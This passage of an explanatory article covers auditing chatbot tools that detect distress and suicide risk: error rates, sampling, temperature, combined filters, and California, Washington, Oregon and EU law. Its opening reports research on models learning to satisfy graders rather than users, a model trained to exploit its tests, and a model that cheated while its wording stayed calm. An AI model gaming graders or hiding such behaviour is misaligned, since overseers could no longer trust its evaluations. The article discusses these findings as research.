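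A more serious possibility is that the model learns to work out what the grader wants and to provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that users, for instance, prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The measure is

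grader gap = share of outputs in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the other party prefers it

If a model uses the style 90% of the time when the grader prefers it and 20% of the time when users do, the gap is 70 points. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap. Because the grader and the users always have opposite preferences, training on a lot of text about one style can't by itself produce the gap.

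The gap grew over the training run, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that required it. To check the method, the researchers measured a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

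Højmark and colleagues did not test empathy or flattery, so extending their findings to either is a guess, though a plausible one. A model that supports distressed users because the conversation looks like a graded test would get the same score as one that supports them reliably, but it might behave differently in a conversation that didn't look like a test.

OpenAI's case meets some of the conditions for this problem, but there is no direct evidence of it. The company used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. Between August and October, the scores for mental health and emotional reliance rose by 65 and 47 percentage points, while the other 11 categories in the addendum rose by about 5 points on average. This could have happened because OpenAI fixed the two areas it worked on, because the model learned what the new graders score highly, or both. The clinicians'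 ratings are better evidence that the improvement is real, since they didn't come from the graders. But they aren't fully independent, because clinicians from the same network wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, and some may have done both jobs. These evaluations have since become a standard part of OpenAI's pre-release testing, according to its notes on GPT-5.1, so later models will have had more opportunity to adapt to them.

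Anthropic warns that training a model not to express distress could teach it to suppress the wording while the internal activity, and its effect on behaviour, remain. The steered model that cheated while its text stayed composed shows what this might look like. It is safer to use a distress score to find the cause and fix it. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find badly designed training tasks, but it estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress Mythos 5.1 expressed in training.

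## What an auditor can check in each method

Suppose a chatbot company alerts a teenager's parent in March because of one conversation, and in November the family asks whether the alert was justified. An auditor who looks into the case has five things to check:

1. The same text gets the same score again.
2. Someone can trace the score to words or other evidence in the text.
3. The company knows the tool's error rates for its own users and for this kind of decision.
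4. The company froze and recorded the version it used in March.
5. The teenager or the parent can contest the result.

| Check | Dictionary | Fine-tuned classifier | Self-hosted language model | Language model through a company's interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score again | Yes: counting involves no chance | Nearly always: the calculation is fixed, apart from rounding differences between machines | Mostly: requires the same prompt, settings and software | Not guaranteed: the provider controls the software and some settings |
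| Traceable | Yes: the matched words are the whole reason | Partly: word attributions are estimates | Partly: a written reason may leave out what mattered | Partly: same problem, and the auditor can't examine the model's activations |
| Known error rates | Only after testing: a word list comes with none for these users | Only after testing: its test set may come from another platform | Only after testing: each prompt has its own error rates | Only after testing: same problem, and some texts may be too private to send |
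| Frozen version | Yes: save the list and the counting program | Yes: save the model, cutoff and software | Yes: save these and the prompt | Only while the provider keeps that version available |
| Contestable | Easiest: the person can point to a misread word | Harder: the person can add context but has no rule to dispute | Partly: the person can dispute the stated reason, which may not be the real one | Partly: same problem, and a rerun may be impossible |

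Dictionaries do best on most of these checks, but no method comes with error rates for a company's own users. A dictionary could pass the other four checks and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Tracing a dictionary score also requires the word list, and LIWC's dictionaries are proprietary. Yeh and colleagues published the analysis code for their depression study without the LIWC resources, so anyone repeating the study needs separate access to LIWC. An auditor can probably get that access more easily than a teenager's family can. A company that writes its own list can show it to anyone.

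Language models can give different answers to the same text because the software often picks each word at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As Abdurahman and colleagues explain, an option with internal score z gets the probability

P(option) = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all options

If a model gives "flag" a probability of 0.8 and "don't flag" 0.2 at a temperature (T) of 1, two runs will agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. At T = 0.5, the probability of "flag" rises to 0.94 and agreement to 89%. As T approaches 0, the model flags the text every time, which makes the answer repeatable, but the record no longer shows that the model gave the opposite answer a 20% probability. A company that can get the probabilities should store them with the decision.

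*A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, a guide for authors and reviewers, also warns about the models' "continuously evolving nature". Once a provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the provider can rerun the March decision. The company can still show the auditor a stored score, but that shows only what the score was. If the company runs the model itself, it can also save a hash, a short code computed from the model's files. If the November hash matches the March one, the files haven't changed. AI companies that use their own models can do this too, but an outside auditor then depends on them for access.

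Whether someone can contest a result depends at least as much on the company's procedures as on the method. The person has to know that the company made a decision, and someone has to have the authority to reverse it. Complaints mostly reveal false alarms, because people the tool missed get no notice to complain about.

### Sampling for an audit

To find missed cases, an auditor needs a random sample that includes people the tool did not flag. The earlier program with 90% recall and 99% specificity flags 11,335 of a million users, and 1,350 of those flagged are at risk. It misses another 150 at-risk users.

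Precision is fairly easy to estimate. If the auditor has raters label 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and they find 120 real cases, the estimate is 12%. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

or about 10% to 14%.

Recall is much harder to check, because only about one unflagged user in 6,600 is a missed case. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain 1.5 missed cases on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none. If an auditor finds none in a sample of n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 0.03%, or 297 missed people, which would put recall at 82%.

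Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff finds more missed cases for the same amount of reading. If the auditor checks one in four of the users there and one in a hundred of everyone else, each missed case found just below the cutoff counts as 4 in the total, and each one found elsewhere counts as 100. The sample still has to include users with the lowest scores, since a message like the student's "lol i'm fine" may score close to zero.

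At least two raters should label each conversation without seeing the tool's score, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

Comparing a tool's results across groups requires more cases than most audits will have. If the tool finds 27 of 30 real cases in one group, its recall is 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. If it finds 270 of 300, the interval runs from about 86% to 93%. An audit with 30 real cases per group could easily miss a serious disparity, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the tool treats the groups equally.

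The company should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, cutoff, word list or software. Running the old and new versions on the same labelled texts makes the comparison more precise, because only the texts they disagree on affect the result. Suppose the new version finds 12 cases that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. If the new version instead found 4 and missed 12, the result would be equally inconclusive, though I expect most safety teams would delay the release. The labelled set also needs new texts from time to time.

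### Combining a dictionary with a classifier

A company can combine the two methods to try to get the advantages of both. In the simplest arrangement, a dictionary filters the texts and a classifier scores only those that pass. If the dictionary has a recall of 60% and the classifier catches 95% of the real cases that reach it, the system catches 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of all real cases. Even a perfect classifier could not raise this above 60%.

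The alternative is to let either tool flag a text. The table compares the arrangements for a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, assuming that the dictionary wrongly flags 2% of users who are not at risk, the classifier wrongly flags 1%, and the two tools make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Recall | Real cases found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary alone | 60% | 900 | 19,970 | 4% |
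| Classifier alone | 95% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Dictionary filter, then classifier | 57% | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Either may flag | 98% | 1,470 | 29,755 | 5% |

The 81% figure assumes that the two tools make errors independently, but a novelist's chapter about suicide may set off both. In the worst case, the dictionary also flags everyone whom the classifier wrongly flags. The filter then removes no false flags, and precision is 8%, lower than with the classifier alone. The real figure will be between 8% and 81%, and the company can only find it by testing the whole system.

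When a dictionary filters texts before they reach a classifier, the classifier's records contain only the texts that passed. A sample from those records would show a recall of 95% when the whole system's recall is 57%, so the auditor has to sample from the texts before they are filtered.

Filters reduce computing costs and the amount of private text a language model processes. A company that wants these benefits should use a very broad list. A list that passes 95% of real cases and 30% of other texts would still remove most texts, and the system's recall would be about 90%.

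Flagging a text when either the dictionary or the classifier flags it catches 45 more real cases than the classifier alone, but adds 19,770 false flags. That might be acceptable if a flag displays a helpline banner, but not if it sends a message to a parent. A short list of explicit phrases need not lower precision, because it could add few flags, most of them correct. It would also guard against a classifier that suddenly fails on obvious cases after an update.

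Dictionaries seem best suited to the third use, checking for drift. The dictionary counts listed words every week without flagging anyone, and the company compares the trend with the classifier's flag rate. If the classifier's flags drop by a third after an update and the word count stays the same, the update is the likely cause. If both drop, users may be writing about different things or using new slang. With around 20,900 matching users a week, random variation is only about 145, or 0.7%, so the company can detect small shifts. A wrong score for one message does little harm, and the company can still run the same list after a provider has withdrawn the old language model.

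### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to include some general-purpose ones. Operators must refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services and publish details of how they do so. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law does not define.

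The wording leaves the criterion unclear. The duty to refer depends on what a user expresses, which readers can label, but the duty to measure concerns suicidal ideation itself, which would need self-reports or interviews. An operator could also cite published evidence from Reddit or a crisis line that provides little information about the operator's own users. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, published by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings.

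From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the bill would also have required counts of detected suicidal ideation and regular independent audits. The referral count is a poor measure of accuracy. If the program in the sampling example issued one referral per flagged user, it would report 11,335. A program with the same recall and 99.9% specificity would report 2,349, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the more accurate program does less.

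Washington and Oregon have similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) summarises their detection standard as "evidence-based or reasonable methods". Both states also require annual referral counts.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which applies mainly to chatbots that children may use. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most duties begin in July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), bears on several of the five checks:

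- **Error rates.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators must assess its risks to children and describe their evaluation methods. The law sets no minimum recall or precision.
- **Audits.** An independent auditor must examine each chatbot by 2029 or before its first release, whichever is later, and then every two years. The audit report must document how the operator tested its safeguards. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.
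- **Changes of version.** A substantial modification requires a new audit first only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.
- **Records.** Operators must keep audit documents for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. They must keep conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm for three years, but only after notifying a parent of an imminent threat or learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.
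- **Contesting a result.** Operators must tell a child when they notify a parent, and must accept incident reports from third parties. The law gives the child no procedure for disputing the judgement.

The rule on records could skew an audit, because the preserved conversations will mostly be ones that the tool flagged. An auditor who wants to estimate recall would have to ask for a random sample, which the law doesn't require. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

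When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's chatbot law requires operators to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, instead reported that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Adam's Law also covers model outputs. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, from encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, and from using flattery "disproportionate to the context". A word list could catch many explicit claims of consciousness, but operators will probably need a learned grader or human readers to judge whether praise is disproportionate.

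Privacy law makes some of this harder to audit. Hanson notes that Washington's My Health My Data Act heavily restricts the use of inferred health data, which includes an algorithm's conclusions about someone's mental state. The scores and labelled conversations an auditor needs are inferred health data. If users can also refuse or withdraw consent, as a Vermont law allows, the people most at risk may be missing from the sample.

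The European Union's AI Act has rules for emotion recognition, but they don't cover inference from text alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. They cover duties that have applied since August 2, 2026, including a duty to inform people exposed to such systems. Earlier guidelines on the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools put inference from written text outside the ban, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

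A dictionary or language model that reads only a user's typed words falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, even if its conclusions are sensitive. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat keystrokes as behavioural biometrics, so a tool that also used typing rhythm to infer emotion could fall within the definition. A voice assistant that inferred distress from a user's tone could too. Permitted emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports an agreement in principle to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.
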